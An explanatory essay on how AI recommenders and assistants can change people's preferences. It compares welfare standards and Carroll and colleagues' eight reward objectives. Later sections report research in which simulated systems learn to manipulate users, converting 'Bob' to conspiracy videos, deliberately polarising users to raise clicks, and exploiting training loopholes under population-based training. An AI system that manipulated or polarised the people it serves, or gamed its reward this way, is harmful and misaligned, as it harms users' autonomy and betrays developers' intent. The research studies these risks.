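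These replies weaken the general case against advertising, but the two-way test can still identify some clear losses. Steedman (2011), in *Advertising, Welfare Economics and Ethics*, describes a trader who uses some of his own goods to make a customer keener on what he sells. Suppose a potato farmer and a wheat farmer each have 100 kg of their crop. Without advertising, they swap 50 kg for 50 kg. With advertising, the potato farmer uses 5 kg of potatoes on promotion and then gets 60 kg of wheat for 40 kg of potatoes. He ends up with more of both foods, while the wheat farmer has 40 kg of each instead of 50 kg. She is worse off by her old preferences, her new ones or any others that favour having more.

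To apply the test, a designer needs ratings of both the old and new items from before and after the change. The result is hard to inflate because the new item has to do well on ratings recorded before the change. However, the test cannot rank the changes people argue about. Permitting all of these changes would let the app keep turning readers into clip-watchers, while forbidding them all would also stop the tutoring program.

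### Accepting a series of small steps

Von Weizsäcker tries to rank outcomes in some of these unresolved cases. He uses the term "adaptive preferences" differently from Elster, to mean that people value their present situation more highly than they would if they were in another one. Someone in Berlin who would rather live in Paris will prefer Paris even more after moving there. Formally, if a person who is used to *x* prefers *y* to *x*, they will still prefer *y* once they are used to *y*.

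The reader fits this definition, since she prefers whichever of articles or clips she is used to. A direct comparison would therefore always favour leaving her where she is. Von Weizsäcker instead asks whether a series of small steps, each an improvement by her preferences at the time, could take her from one to the other, and whether any such series could take her back. If such steps can lead in only one direction, he ranks the option they lead to above the one they start from.

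Suppose the app also offers illustrated explainers.

| What she is used to | Article | Explainer | Clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Explainers | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| Clips | 2 | 5 | 8 |

The user moves from articles to explainers because she rates explainers at 7 and articles at 6. Once she is used to explainers, she moves to clips, which she rates at 8 and explainers at 7. She then has no reason to reverse either step. By this method, clips are better than articles, even though she would have refused to move directly from articles to clips.

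The method would be useless if a series of improvements could lead people back to where they started. Von Weizsäcker (2014), in *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability*, states that such circles are impossible if and only if preferences are adaptive in his sense. The 2013 draft shows that the proof needs further conditions, including that small changes in the goods do not cause sudden jumps in preference and that people always want more of everything.

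The same draft gives an example of what can go wrong without them. A person used to option A ranks three options B, A, C. Once used to B, they rank them C, B, A, and once used to C, they rank them A, C, B. These preferences are adaptive, yet the person willingly moves from A to B to C and back to A. A feed of separate items, many of which people want only once, seems closer to this example than to the theorem. Some people's preferences are also not adaptive. A listener who tires of whatever they have heard lately may want jazz after a month of folk and folk after a month of jazz.

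For a designer, the bigger worry is who chooses the steps. Von Weizsäcker assumes that people would rather take a series of improvements than stay put, even knowing that their preferences will change along the way. That is plausible for someone whose income is rising, but less so for the reader if someone tells her at the start that the explainers lead to clips. A company that surveyed people after each small change could get approval every time by testing many routes and keeping the ones that users welcomed at each stage. In *Freedom and Adaptive Preferences* (2024), von Weizsäcker still defends the larger aim of judging an economy only by individuals' own preferences while admitting that the economy changes them.

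### Asking what people want to want

People have preferences about their own preferences. In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described an unwilling addict, who wants a drug but also wants not to be moved by that desire, and a willing addict, who has the same craving and is content with it. Franklin and colleagues give the example of people who notice sexist or racist instincts in themselves and wish they did not have them.

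This seems to explain much of the difference between the reader and the student. Many students wish they liked mathematics, but few readers wish they found long articles dull. The explanation would be reversed if the student had never wanted to like mathematics, or if the reader had always felt too serious and wanted to enjoy something silly.

Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, go further and model people who choose the outlook by which they will judge their experiences. Each person weighs future outcomes partly by their current outlook and partly by the one they expect to have. In the online appendix, Bernheim and colleagues (2020) write the value of adopting a new outlook as

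(1 − λ) × value by the new outlook + λ × value by the current outlook,

where λ is the weight on the current outlook and both values refer to what the person would do after the change. If the reader keeps her tastes, she reads articles worth 6. If she adopts the taste for clips, the value is 8(1 − λ) + 3λ, which is greater than 6 only if λ is below 0.4. A person with a flexible outlook would welcome the change, and one who is more attached to her present tastes would not.

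The appendix also covers a case with two actions and a range of outlooks between two extremes. The best choice is always one extreme or the other, depending on which side of a threshold the person starts on. If real people behaved like this, a small push from a system could move someone who starts near the threshold to the opposite extreme.

The theory describes how people choose their own outlook, which does not by itself justify an app choosing for them. It does give a reason to ask people, before the app changes their tastes, whether they would like to acquire the new ones. Their answers could also help rank options when their choices conflict. *Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences* proposes using data on second-order preferences to refine the welfare rankings of Bernheim and Rangel, whose rule leaves two options unranked when a person chooses differently between them under different presentations.

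Von Weizsäcker thinks this approach reintroduces fixed preferences at a higher level. If people's preferences about their preferences never changed, economists would again have a fixed standard to measure against, but there is little reason to expect those preferences to stay fixed. An app full of productivity videos can change what people want to like as well as what they like, and the company can then report that its users have become the people they wanted to be.

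Franklin and colleagues also caution that a weak wish to have different preferences should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference. For example, someone who vaguely feels they ought to like opera may be better off with the music they love.

### Looking at how the preference formed

Perhaps the student's story seems better because of how we imagine the change happened. We picture him solving harder and harder problems and starting to see how they fit together, and the reader scrolling passively through an endless feed. If the tutoring program had instead hooked the student with random prizes, like a slot machine, and the reader had discovered a brilliant film-maker who works in two-minute pieces, many people would prefer the reader's story.

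One view is that a preference deserves weight if the person acquired it in an acceptable way. Franklin and colleagues report Ben Colburn's argument that subliminal influence is wrong because people cannot correctly understand why they have the resulting preference. Manipulation and induced addiction fail this standard, while learning and deliberate work on one's own character pass.

*Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) formally defines a "manipulation externality" for hypothetical economies with AI systems far more capable than the institutions that govern them. It occurs when one party changes how another forms preferences, the change affects which affordable options that person would prefer, and nobody has anticipated it, paid for it or authorised it through a system of rights. A change is benign if it results from public information or from the person's own "admissible" learning.

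The definition depends heavily on the word "admissible". In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue that every attempt to clean up preferences has this kind of problem. Designers can discard uninformed or addicted choices, or defer to people's preferences about their preferences, but each fix needs an outside value judgement, such as what counts as full information. They want systems to represent people's values and reasons explicitly instead, so that the system can distinguish a change the person would endorse on reflection from drift under pressure. They acknowledge that this work is still mostly theoretical.

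A designer can turn part of this view into a test. The company could explain to a random half of its users how the feed came to show them so many clips, and offer them an easy way to reset it. It counts in favour of the new taste if people who understand the process still want clips, and against it if many of them reset the feed. The company should check that people have understood the explanation, because a notice that nobody reads would spoil the test. Even a good process can lead to a bad result, because people can reason carefully and still end up wanting something that harms them.

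### Weighing one self against another

Parfit imagines a young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman who will inherit a lot of land and intends to give it to the peasants. He fears that he will become less idealistic, so he signs a document that only his wife can revoke and makes her promise not to revoke it, even if he later begs her to. When he does beg her in middle age, she may feel that she owes her loyalty to the young man who asked for the promise. Parfit thinks the psychological connections between a person's earlier and later selves vary in strength, so conflicts between those selves can resemble conflicts between two people.

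If so, we might treat the selves as we treat people with competing interests and give each some weight. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew proposes that a person should make decisions using a weighted average of the values of their past, present and future selves.

For the reader, equal weights favour the app only if the article is also rated by the later self, who exists because of the app. Counting that rating, the clip scores 3 and 8, for an average of 5.5, and the article scores 6 and 2, for an average of 4. Without the app, the reader would have gone on rating the article at 6, so its average would be 6, higher than the clip's 5.5. If *w* is the weight on the earlier self, the first calculation favours the clip whenever *w* is below two thirds, and the second only when it is below 0.4. Between those values, the verdict depends on whether the preferences of a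 self the app created count against leaving the reader alone.

Both calculations also depend on an 8 from the later self meaning the same as an 8 from the earlier one. If she merely rates more generously now, the 8 is too high. A system could also inflate either average by making the later self wildly enthusiastic. If she came to rate clips at 10, the clip's average would be 6.5, and the change would pass even the stricter calculation. A designer could limit this by capping how much later enthusiasm can add.

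In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul raises a difficulty about the earlier ratings. A person can learn what some experiences, such as having a child, are like only by having them, and those experiences may also change what the person cares about. Beforehand, the person cannot assign them a value in the usual way. Paul suggests that such choices may depend on whether the person wants to discover who they would become.

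The student's initial 3 for mathematics may be a rating of this kind, since he had little idea what it was like to be good at it. The reader had probably seen plenty of clips before she installed the app, so her 3 deserves more trust. If a system may have a transformative effect, its designer could at least ask people whether they want to try it and make it easy to leave, though anyone who stays will make that decision with changed preferences.

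### Opportunity, ability and experience

Other approaches give up the assumption that satisfying preferences makes people better off, which Khosrowi and Beck found poorly defended in recommender research. In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), the economist Robert Sugden argues that we should judge economic arrangements by the opportunities they give people, whatever those people prefer and however often their preferences change. He sees people as taking responsibility for their own choices over time, so when someone changes their mind, nobody has to decide whether the earlier or the later self was right.

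By this standard, the reader has lost nothing if good articles are still as easy to find as before. A designer would measure which options people can reach, how much effort each takes and how hard it is to leave the service. A count of options alone is easy to inflate, because a thousand nearly identical clips would raise it by a thousand while adding very little opportunity. The standard also conflicts with the evidence on self-control. Sugden sees little value in helping people restrict their own later choices, but participants in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues were willing to give up money to keep a feature that helped them do so.

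Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum focus on capabilities, meaning what people are able to do and be. Sen mostly leaves the choice of capabilities to public discussion. Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), proposes a list of ten that every society should secure, including health, education and control over one's environment. Both developed the approach partly because people who have adapted to deprivation may not complain even when they are malnourished.

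A designer can distinguish the student from the reader by looking at their capabilities, without asking how they feel. The student can now solve problems that were beyond him, and he can still play games if he wants to. The reader may have lost the ability to follow a long argument, or she may just have lost interest in doing it. To find out, the designer could ask her to read a demanding article and answer questions about it, then compare her results with those of similar people who never used the app. If she does as well as they do, the case for calling her new taste a harm is weaker.

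*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) applies a similar idea to AI, warning that a system can become very good at satisfying "wants it helps to induce, intensify, or narrow". Ruan defines a system's value as what it adds to people's lasting capabilities to flourish, compared with what would have happened without it. On her account, large gains in one area cannot make up for falling below a critical level in another. She deliberately gives no formula, so a designer would still have to choose the areas, the critical levels and what to compare against.

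Measured ability is harder to inflate than a rating, because making a person fonder of clips doesn't raise their score on a reading test. But a tutoring program can drill pupils in the kinds of question that appear in the test. Edelman and colleagues point out that political pressure to raise standardised scores has drawn schools away from aims such as creativity. The main objection to measuring ability is that somebody has to decide which abilities matter, and someone who is happy with her clips may resent a company that scores her on comprehension.

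The last alternative is to measure how people feel from moment to moment. Daniel Kahneman and others revived this idea in economics in the 1990s, and researchers now use phones to ask people about their mood at random times. If the reader feels better during her evenings with clips than she did with articles, and no worse at other times, the change is a gain by this standard, whatever her earlier self would have thought.

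A company that asked people how they felt only while they were using its app could raise the result by making sessions pleasant, even if people were irritable afterwards. It should therefore ask at random times of day, including when the app is closed. Even an accurate measurement of how people feel would not satisfy everyone. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. He expected most people to refuse to plug in for life because they want to do things, not just feel as if they were doing them. The student might also score badly on this measure, since he may love mathematics and still feel frustrated for most of the time he spends on it.

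## Writing the decision as a formula: eight candidate objectives

Someone who decides that the news reader's earlier ratings should count must still specify how the software scores a year in which her ratings change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) provides a notation for such decisions and uses it to compare eight objectives. It concludes that each one either rewards a system for changing people in ways they may not want or makes the system too cautious to be very useful.

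### A model in which the judge can change

Engineers often describe a series of decisions as a Markov decision process. At each step the system observes the state of the world, such as what is on a viewer's screen, and takes an action, which earns a reward and affects the next state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy earns the highest total reward on average. The same reward function sets the reward at every step.

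In a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, the reward function depends on the person's evaluative state, which can change. This state covers everything about the person that affects how they score events, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. A transition rule gives the probabilities of the next state of the world and the next evaluative state, both of which can depend on the system's action.

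A person in one evaluative state can also score events that happen while they are in another. In the paper's main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy videos, which turn him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which leaves him in his original state or returns him to it. In his original state, Bob objects to being shown the videos even at times when he would believe them. Once converted, he wants to be shown them even at times when he would not believe them.

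| Who is scoring | Do nothing | Show a conspiracy video |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Converted Bob | −100 | 100 |

The best policy is never to show the videos according to the original Bob's scores, but always to show them according to the converted Bob's. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best under every reachable reward function, meaning every one that the person has some chance of acquiring under some policy. The designer has to decide whose scores to use in an ambiguous situation, but can otherwise use a policy that all the person's possible selves consider best.

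The paper defines influence by comparison with an inaction policy, under which the system never does anything. A policy influences the person if it changes the probabilities of the paths their evaluative state could take. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is best by that objective influences the person. Intent doesn't matter under this definition, so if a company rewarded a feed purely for picking videos at random, and random videos happened to change viewers' tastes, the objective would still create an influence incentive.

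A designer who treats the evaluative state as one more fact about the world and keeps a single reward function must still specify whose scores apply at each step. The obvious choice is to use the scores the person has at that moment, but that is just one of the eight objectives. Carroll and colleagues prove that an ordinary Markov decision process can represent the chosen objective if the state includes the full history, so the difficulty lies in choosing the objective rather than expressing it mathematically.

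### The eight objectives

Suppose the system makes *n* decisions, at steps 0 to *n* − 1. Let *e*ₜ be the person's evaluative state at step *t*, so *e*₀ is the initial state and *e*ₙ the final state. Let *r*(*e*, *t*) be the score the person would give to what happens at step *t* if they were in evaluative state *e*. All totals are averages over any randomness.

| Objective | What the designer asks for | Rationale | Main failure |
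|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Highest sum of *r*(*e*ₜ, *t*) | The person living through a moment should judge it | Rewards moving people into states that give higher scores |
| Final reward | Highest sum of *r*(*e*ₙ, *t*) | People judge best in hindsight | Ignores every earlier objection to being changed |
| Initial reward | Highest sum of *r*(*e*₀, *t*) | If later preferences do not count, there seems to be no reason to change them | Locks in early preferences, and can still change people and make them unhappy |
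| Natural-shifts reward | Highest sum of *r*(*e*, *t*), weighting each *e* by its probability at step *t* under inaction | People's preferences develop anyway, and the system should follow | Cannot improve on that development, and can still push people away from it |
| Constrained real-time reward | Highest sum of *r*(*e*ₜ, *t*) among policies that leave the probabilities of *e*'s path as they are under inaction | Current scores are safe to use if the system cannot change the person | Rules out helpful influence, and may leave only inaction |
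| Myopic reward | Highest *r*(*e*ₜ, *t*) at each step, ignoring later steps | A system that ignores the future has no reason to manipulate it | Some influence pays immediately, and the system is less capable |
| Privileged reward | Highest sum of *r*(*c*, *t*), where *c* is one chosen state | One state, such as a well-informed one, gives the right scores | Someone has to choose *c*, and serving it can still push people away from it |
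| Pareto-efficient unambiguous desirability (ParetoUD) | A policy that every reachable *e* scores at least as highly as inaction, and that no other such policy improves on | Having the system should be at least as good as not having it, by all the person's possible selves | Inaction may be the only policy that qualifies |

In the last row, one policy improves on another if at least one reachable self scores it higher and none scores it lower.

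Six of the eight formulas have rough equivalents in earlier work, and some correspond to positions that philosophers and economists have defended. The other two, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD, are the paper's own proposals. Initial reward uses the person's earlier preferences, while final reward uses the later ones. ParetoUD takes the requirement that the earlier and later selves both agree and extends it to include every self the person could become. It also applies this requirement to influence, so a system may change someone as long as none of those selves would have preferred inaction.

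### Bob over three steps

Suppose the system makes three decisions, starting with the original Bob. Under real-time reward, he scores the first video at −100. By the second step he is a conspiracy theorist, and he scores the next two videos at 100 each, for a total of 100. Doing nothing gives a reward of 10 at each step, for a total of 30, so the best policy is to convert him. With only two decisions, converting him would total 0 and doing nothing would total 20, so converting him is better only if the system makes at least three decisions.

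| Objective | Show a video at every step | Do nothing | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | Show videos |
| Final | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 | 30 | Show videos |
| Initial | −300 | 30 | Do nothing |
| Natural-shifts | −300 | 30 | Do nothing |
| Constrained real-time | Not allowed | 30 | Do nothing |
| Myopic (first step only) | −100 | 10 | Do nothing |
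| Privileged, using the original Bob | −300 | 30 | Do nothing |
| Privileged, using the converted Bob | 300 | −300 | Show videos |
| ParetoUD | Fails, because the original Bob scores it at −300 and inaction at 30 | Passes | Do nothing |

Final reward favours conversion even more strongly, because the converted Bob scores all three videos, including the first one, which the original Bob hated. Even with only one decision, showing the video would score 100 and not showing it would score 10.

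Initial reward gives the answer most people would want, but only because the company recorded Bob's scores before he changed. If he had already been a conspiracy theorist at that point, showing him videos throughout would score 300 and doing nothing would score −300. If he then lost interest by chance, the highest-scoring policy would be to convert him again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Collecting his scores again later may not help, because if the system has kept showing him conspiracy videos, he will probably ask for more.

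Under natural-shifts reward, the converted Bob's scores apply only to the first step, because without the system he would return to his original state after one step. The best three-step plan is to show one more video and then stop, which scores 100 + 10 + 10 = 120. But many systems make a new plan after every step. Each new plan would start with another video, so such a system would never stop.

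The paper then applies the same numbers to a different story. Diana is tired and scrolling on the sofa, and an AI personal trainer can either encourage her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she scores encouragement at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once energised, she scores encouragement at 100 and being left alone at −100, even for times when she is tired. Many people would side with the energised Diana but with the original Bob. The two problems are mathematically identical, though, so any formula that uses only the scores and probabilities must give the same policy for both.

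A fuller description might distinguish the two cases, for instance by recording how each change came about. Carroll and colleagues accept this, and also that a designer could easily choose a suitable objective for each case. But they doubt that anyone could do so for a social media feed, which may affect a person's hobbies, travel plans and politics in the same week.

### Adding up scores from different selves

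A defender of real-time reward might accept the result for Bob. If he really gets 100 from each video after his conversion, perhaps he is better off, and the example seems wrong only because we do not believe the numbers.

This defence needs two contested assumptions: that a person's welfare is the sum of their scores over time, and that scores from different selves are on the same scale. Every objective except myopic reward adds up scores over time, but only some, including real-time reward, add up scores from different selves.

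The original Bob's −100 may be too small, since he is objecting to a lasting change. But a larger objection only increases the plan length at which converting him scores higher. If he scored the first video at −1,000, converting him would still score higher in any plan of 13 steps or more. He could prevent the conversion by raising his objection in line with the length of the plan, but the converted Bob could then raise his own scores, and neither would have a reason to stop raising them.

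Maximising real-time reward can lead a system to choose actions that every self opposes. In another of the paper's examples, a person's first self scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, and their second self scores inaction at 25 and influence at 20. Both selves prefer inaction by 5 points. Three steps of inaction total 15, but two steps of influence followed by one of inaction total 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, because the second self scores both actions 20 points higher than the first self does.

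Carroll and colleagues think the system should respect what the selves agree on. That seems right if the scores express what the person wants the system to do. If they measure how happy the person feels, the case for influence is much stronger, since the second self is happier whatever happens. A designer who plans to add up scores over time therefore needs to know which of the two they measure.

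### The reluctant poet

An objective that ignores later preferences can still give the system a reason to change them. The paper shows this with the example of a reluctant poet, adapted from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He is not pursuing it. His AI assistant could motivate him to, but if he does become a poet, he will hate it.

Under initial reward, the best policy is to make Derek a poet and keep encouraging him for as long as the system runs. Once he is a poet, he scores each step of that life at −10. The life he wanted brings a state of mind in which he no longer wants it, so serving his initial preferences moves him away from them. The policy would be the same however low his scores as a poet were, even at −1,000 per step, because initial reward does not use his later scores.

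Natural-shifts reward has the same result, since Derek would stay ambitious without the system. Privileged reward does too if the designer chooses the ambitious Derek's scores. Under final reward, the best policy is to keep him writing until the last step and then let him stop, apparently so that the ambitious Derek approves of it all in retrospect. Real-time reward, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD all leave him alone.

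The same problem can arise with a modest goal. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so a health app can get him to drink two by making him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three. His day then improves from −1 to 0 by his initial scores, but it is worth −5 by the scores he has once he is anxious.

Initial reward also does badly with clickbait. In the paper's example, misleading headlines please readers at first but make them stop trusting the feed. Readers score clickbait highly while they still trust the feed, and the objective keeps using those scores, so it continues to recommend clickbait after the trust is gone.

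### How the objectives match current practice

A recommender trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error aimed at the highest total reward over many steps) is usually rewarded for clicks. Each click reflects the user's evaluative state at that moment, so Carroll and colleagues match these systems to real-time reward. Most recommenders in use optimize only for the immediate response, which is closer to myopic reward.

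Some developers build a model of what people want and then train a system to maximise that model's scores. If the model is based on one person's initial preferences and stays fixed, this resembles initial reward. In the paper's hypothetical example, a therapy chatbot's model comes from a client who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot might go on encouraging those patterns, even if the client would otherwise have come to question them.

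Chat assistants are harder to classify. Their developers often train them on ratings that people give after reading an answer. If each word counts as a step, this resembles final reward, because the reader rates the answer after it has affected their thinking. If each complete answer counts as a step, it resembles myopic reward. A developer must therefore decide what counts as a step before identifying the incentives a training method creates.

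These matches also rely on three simplifications. The information available to the system must reveal the evaluative state of whoever gives the feedback. People in the same evaluative state must change in the same way, so the system can learn from one person how another will respond. And the training must cover the people and situations the system will be used on.

Real training data seldom meet these conditions. They mix scores from many people in many moods, and the people who rate a chatbot's answers are often paid annotators who never use it for their own purposes. Carroll and colleagues say that such a mixture amounts to a privileged reward whose chosen state may not be any real person's. They consider their matches favourable interpretations, because an accidental mixture is unlikely to balance a person's selves correctly.

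The matches describe what a training method would reward if it worked perfectly. They are not evidence that any particular feed or chatbot has learned to convert its users. According to the paper, it is still unclear whether commercial recommenders trained by reinforcement learning have found harmful long-term strategies.

### Does every objective really fail?

The paper's examples are tiny, with one to three states of the world and two or three actions. They prove that each objective can go wrong, but not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues label the best policies in five examples as desirable, undesirable or hard to assess, and say that readers may disagree with the labels. Where several policies tied for best, they listed the one that seemed worst. Real-time reward gets an undesirable label only in the conspiracy example, but five hand-picked examples are weak evidence of how it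 would perform in a feed with millions of users.

Constrained real-time reward gets no undesirable labels, but the complaint is that it nearly always recommends doing nothing. It does so because, in most of these examples, any other action would change the person's evaluative state, and the objective includes a rule against changing people. Real services can do many useful things that barely change anyone, such as finding a film that someone has asked for by name, so the examples cannot show how much a service could still do under the rule.

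Taken literally, the rule is still very strict, because it requires exactly the same probabilities as under inaction, and almost any recommendation will affect somebody's mood. A designer could allow small differences, but would then have to decide how small and in which evaluations.

ParetoUD is less restrictive when a person's selves agree. In one example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Taylor's cook, teacher and undecided selves all think staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the system may encourage either career, and the objective does not determine which.

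The more ways a system can change people, the less ParetoUD allows it to do, because more selves have to agree. Suppose the system that can show Bob conspiracy videos can also offer him a history course. The original Bob would enjoy it, as would the keen historian he would become, but a conspiracy theorist would hate it. ParetoUD rules the course out because Bob could become a conspiracy theorist, even if the system would never show him a conspiracy video. A weaker system that could not convert him could offer the course.

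ParetoUD can also be too permissive. In the water example, it allows the app to make Charlie anxious. Both the calm Charlie and the anxious Charlie would rather drink two units than one, so every self prefers the policy to inaction. None of them scores the change from calm to anxious. The paper lists this as a general limitation of the model. People can score what a system does, but they cannot directly score becoming a different kind of person, so the model does not explicitly represent preferences about one's own preferences.

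### What counts as doing nothing

Natural-shifts reward, constrained real-time reward, ParetoUD and the definition of influence itself all depend on the inaction policy. For a personal trainer, inaction could mean sending no messages. For a feed, it could mean a blank page, a newest-first list or the company's previous algorithm, and each would affect people differently. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as inaction and admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

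The choice of reference can reverse the result. Suppose Bob's video service has always shown conspiracy videos, and the designer of a new algorithm uses the old one as the reference. Constrained real-time reward then requires the new algorithm to convert Bob, because the old one would have done so. ParetoUD also requires it to show a video at every step, since the converted Bob would score anything else below the old algorithm. Both objectives protect people from changes relative to the reference, so they work poorly when the reference is poor.

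### Knowing who is judging

Carroll and colleagues assume that the designer knows every reward function a person could have and how the person moves between them. They argue that this assumption strengthens their conclusion, since even perfect knowledge would not settle whose scores should count. The cases of Diana and Bob support this argument, because measuring those scores better would not distinguish the two cases.

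Uncertainty about evaluative states does, however, affect how much the cautious objectives restrict the system. The paper treats a person's reward function as whatever the best available method would learn from them, and current methods do not separate preferences from beliefs, hunger or passing moods. If a shopper stops wanting a heater after the system truthfully reports that it is a fire risk, this can count as a change in their reward function, and constrained real-time reward would then forbid the warning. Carroll and colleagues think that changes in belief should generally not count, but separating them from changes in preference is difficult. A designer who did so would also need a rule to stop the system from gaining by misleading people.

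Ordinary logs also lack most of the scores these formulas need. A click shows how someone responds to a video in their current state, but not how they would have scored it a year earlier, or how they would score it if they had become a conspiracy theorist. The paper suggests learning from many different people, on the assumption that someone else's present state can stand in for a state this person might reach. That might work for a taste in films, but it is less convincing for a personal ambition like Derek's.

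### Other candidates and a later proposal

The eight objectives are not the only possible ones. The paper says that a straightforward solution may not exist, but it does not prove that a good objective is impossible. Pettigrew's weighted average of a person's selves can be written as a privileged reward by using the average as the chosen set of scores. For Bob, that formula would recommend the conspiracy videos unless the original Bob had at least about 65% of the weight. The designer would have to defend that percentage, just as they would have to defend choosing a single self.

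Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic. Even without a theory of which preferences count, people manage to help friends whose preferences change. They suggest aiming for AI systems that make similarly acceptable compromises, even if those compromises aren't optimal under any formula.

Kanwal and Tran argue that AI developers should stop treating preferences as fixed targets to infer and optimise. They want designers to regulate how preferences develop over time instead of choosing which ones to satisfy. They think a person's values should stay coherent, well grounded in evidence and endorsed on reflection. They also think the system should avoid manipulating people and should leave them more capable when the future is uncertain.

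They also divide preferences into layers: immediate wants, practical goals, longer-term commitments and identity, and abstract values. This could make the cautious objectives more useful. For instance, a designer might let a music service change which songs people want tonight but require much stronger grounds for anything likely to change their politics. The dynamic-reward model combines all the layers into a single evaluative state, so a rule against changing that state applies equally to people's taste in songs and their ideology.

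Their conditions still need definitions before a designer can use them. The converted Bob may have coherent beliefs and endorse them after long reflection, so the conditions on coherence and reflection would not protect him. The conditions on evidence and manipulation might, but someone would have to decide what counts as good evidence and what counts as manipulation. A video service would be making those decisions about its own feed.

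## Limiting the system's incentive to change people

A designer who cannot say which changes in a person are good can still try to ensure that the system gains nothing by causing them. The designer could shorten the system's horizon, penalise preference shifts, ignore any reward that comes from changing the person, or set a hard limit on how much people may change. The last three options compare people with a baseline path, which someone has to choose.

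### How far ahead the system plans

The simplest way to limit a system's incentive to change people is to shorten the horizon over which it is rewarded. A system rewarded only for the next click gains nothing by changing a viewer so that they click more next month. Shortening the horizon also requires neither a baseline nor an estimate of anyone's preferences. But Carroll and colleagues, in their comparison of the eight objectives, find that lengthening the horizon affects influence in three ways, one of which is helpful.

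With a longer horizon, a system can learn more ways to influence people. If it takes 20 recommendations to give a viewer a new taste, a system that trains over 5 at a time cannot learn that this plan increases its reward, because it can never carry out the whole plan.

A longer horizon also gives the system more time to make up for clicks it loses while influencing people. Suppose a viewer clicks on 5 items a day, and the service could raise this to 6 by first spending 20 days showing items the viewer ignores. Over 60 days, this would produce 240 clicks instead of 300, but over any period longer than 120 days it would increase the total. Even if it added only 0.1 clicks a day, it would increase the total over any period longer than 1,020 days.

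Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for real-time reward, which scores each step by the person's preferences at that step. In their theorem, a person has two possible reward functions, and a certain action switches them permanently from the first to the second. If the system can earn a higher long-run average reward after the switch than it ever could without it, every optimal policy makes the switch when the horizon is long enough. The theorem applies equally to a pupil who comes to enjoy algebra and does more exercises, so proving that a system has an incentive to change someone does not prove that the change is bad.

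A longer horizon can help by revealing delayed harm. Suppose ordinary news gets 2 clicks a day from a reader who trusts the feed. A misleading clickbait headline gets 3, but the reader then loses trust and clicks only once a day, whatever the feed shows. A system that counts only today's clicks will choose the clickbait. A system that counts today's and tomorrow's clicks can get the most, 5, by planning ordinary news for today and clickbait for tomorrow. If it makes a new plan every morning, it will keep postponing the clickbait. According to the paper, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

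A longer horizon helps only if the loss of trust eventually reduces clicks. If readers resented the headlines but clicked on them anyway, it would not reveal the problem. A very short horizon also removes the system's incentive to influence people in ways they would welcome. For example, a tutoring program whose reward depends only on the pupil's next answer tends to set exercises the pupil can already do.

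### Short horizons that turn out to be long

A system may optimise over a longer horizon than its designer wants. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies algorithms that can improve their results by changing the data they receive later. The paper calls an incentive hidden if the algorithm behaves as though the incentive did not exist, and revealed if the algorithm would learn to act on it more often than chance, given enough capacity and training.

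In their first test, a program predicts two random numbers, each from a bell curve centred on zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. The researchers added a loophole that stops the second number varying in the next round if the program predicts more than 0.5 for the first. Using the loophole adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error on the first number, but it can reduce the error on the second by more than that. Ordinary training adjusts the program to reduce its current error, and programs trained this way did not use the loophole.

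The researchers then added a second level of training, called population-based training. It runs several copies of a program side by side and periodically replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best fifth. A copy that happens to use the loophole has a lower error at the next comparison, so the method makes more copies of it. Many programs then exploited the loophole, although the researchers had not changed how they measured error.

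The second test is a repeated game in which a program plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns more in the current round, while cooperating increases the reward in the next round. A program designed to maximize only the current reward should therefore always defect. But some programs learned to cooperate under both population-based training and Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience.

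Something similar could happen at a company that trains its feed on immediate clicks but compares versions every three months and keeps the one that retained the most users. The company would then be selecting versions over a long horizon, even though it trains each one over a short horizon.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service whose users become more interested in whatever they are shown. Population-based training changed users' interests earlier, faster and further than ordinary training did. The researchers tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves each program to a different copy of the environment at every step so that no program benefits from the changes it causes. Context swapping worked in the two simple tests but not in the news service.

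### A simulated feed that polarises its users

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, tested what a recommender learns when it is designed to plan ahead. Their simulated recommender makes 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and its objective is to get as many clicks as possible. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing item and a 10% chance for any other. Seeing items from the opposing side makes partisan users more likely to click on their own side's items, up to a maximum chance of 75%. The researchers based this rule loosely on studies of social media.

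The recommender, trained with Q-learning, learned a strategy with three phases. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session on left-wing and centrist items, which revealed the user's leanings. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing items, which these users seldom clicked on but which polarised them. It then showed mostly left-wing items for the rest of the session. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It also used this strategy on partisan users who were not in its training. It could not polarise centrists, so it showed them what they already liked.

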